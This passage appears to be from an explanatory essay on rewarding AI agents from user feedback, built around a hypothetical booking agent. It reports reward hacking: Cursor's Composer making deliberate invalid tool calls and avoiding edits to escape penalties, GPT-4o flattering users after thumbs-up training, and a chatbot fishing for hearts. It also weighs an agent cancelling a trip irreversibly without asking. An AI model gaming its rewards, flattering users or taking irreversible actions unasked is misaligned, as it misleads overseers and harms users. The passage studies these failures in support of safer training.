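| Given what the agent had seen, should it have cancelled A without asking? | Good/bad label | Bad |
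| Would asking first have been better? | Comparison with a fixed default | Yes |
| Was the report complete and accurate? | Good/bad label | Good |
| Did the user get what they wanted? | Good/bad label | Depends on which trip they meant |

She should answer the questions about the decision before she learns the result, to limit outcome bias. If there is a copy of the booking system, she can also compare the real action with a branch in which the agent asked first.

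The developer needs two samples for this stage. The first, drawn from complaints and denied requests, supplies mistakes to train on, but it would make the agent look far worse than it is if used to judge it. The 300 or 3,000 labels for the decision rule must therefore come from a second, random sample of irreversible actions. Mixing in some anchor cases shows whether the labellers' standards have moved, and adding seeded cases shows how much they miss.

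### Training on both formats

Reviewed labels can train the model that estimates q, and comparisons can train a separate model that ranks the acceptable drafts. Adding everything into one score is riskier, because a draft's pleasantness or speed could offset a high chance of disaster.

In an experiment with a chatbot at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict an absolute label, whether a user would put a heart on a response. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on pairwise comparisons. The largest weight on hearts led users to give 28% more of them, but it lowered the model's helpfulness and safety scores. The model also began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

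The heart model wasn't calibrated for a decision rule either. Only about 0.1% of real responses get a heart, but Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the training data, so a response with a predicted 10% chance of a heart would really get one about 0.1% of the time. This didn't matter for comparing versions of the chatbot, which was their purpose. Across ten versions, the model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from real users.

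In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after release because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched the update because its tests with users looked good.

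Those tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and side-by-side comparisons, so collecting both formats didn't reveal the problem. Both came from users judging a response soon after reading it. The two formats check each other much better when they come from different people with different information, such as a rating from the user and a comparison from a reviewer who has read the full log.

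The closest deployed example to the booking agent is Cursor's coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to the agent's work into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

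Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

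A booking agent could easily learn to always ask before cancelling if asking always scores 0 and only cancellations can be labeled "bad". Labeling questions too, with a small penalty for unnecessary ones, would correct this. If the penalty for a question is 0.5, the agent should cancel when it is more than 85% sure, instead of 90%. The penalty should stay small for irreversible actions, since at 10 the agent would never ask.

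Training also makes the earlier estimates out of date. The 3,000 labels that put the old agent's bad rate below 0.1% don't apply to the new one, which may cancel in situations where the old one asked for permission. Cursor can release several versions a day because it checks each on a set of tests and programmers can usually reverse a bad edit. A developer whose agent takes irreversible actions should release updates more slowly, and have the agent keep asking for permission until reviewers have labelled enough of the new version's decisions. Most of these decisions can be proposals that the agent hasn't yet carried out.
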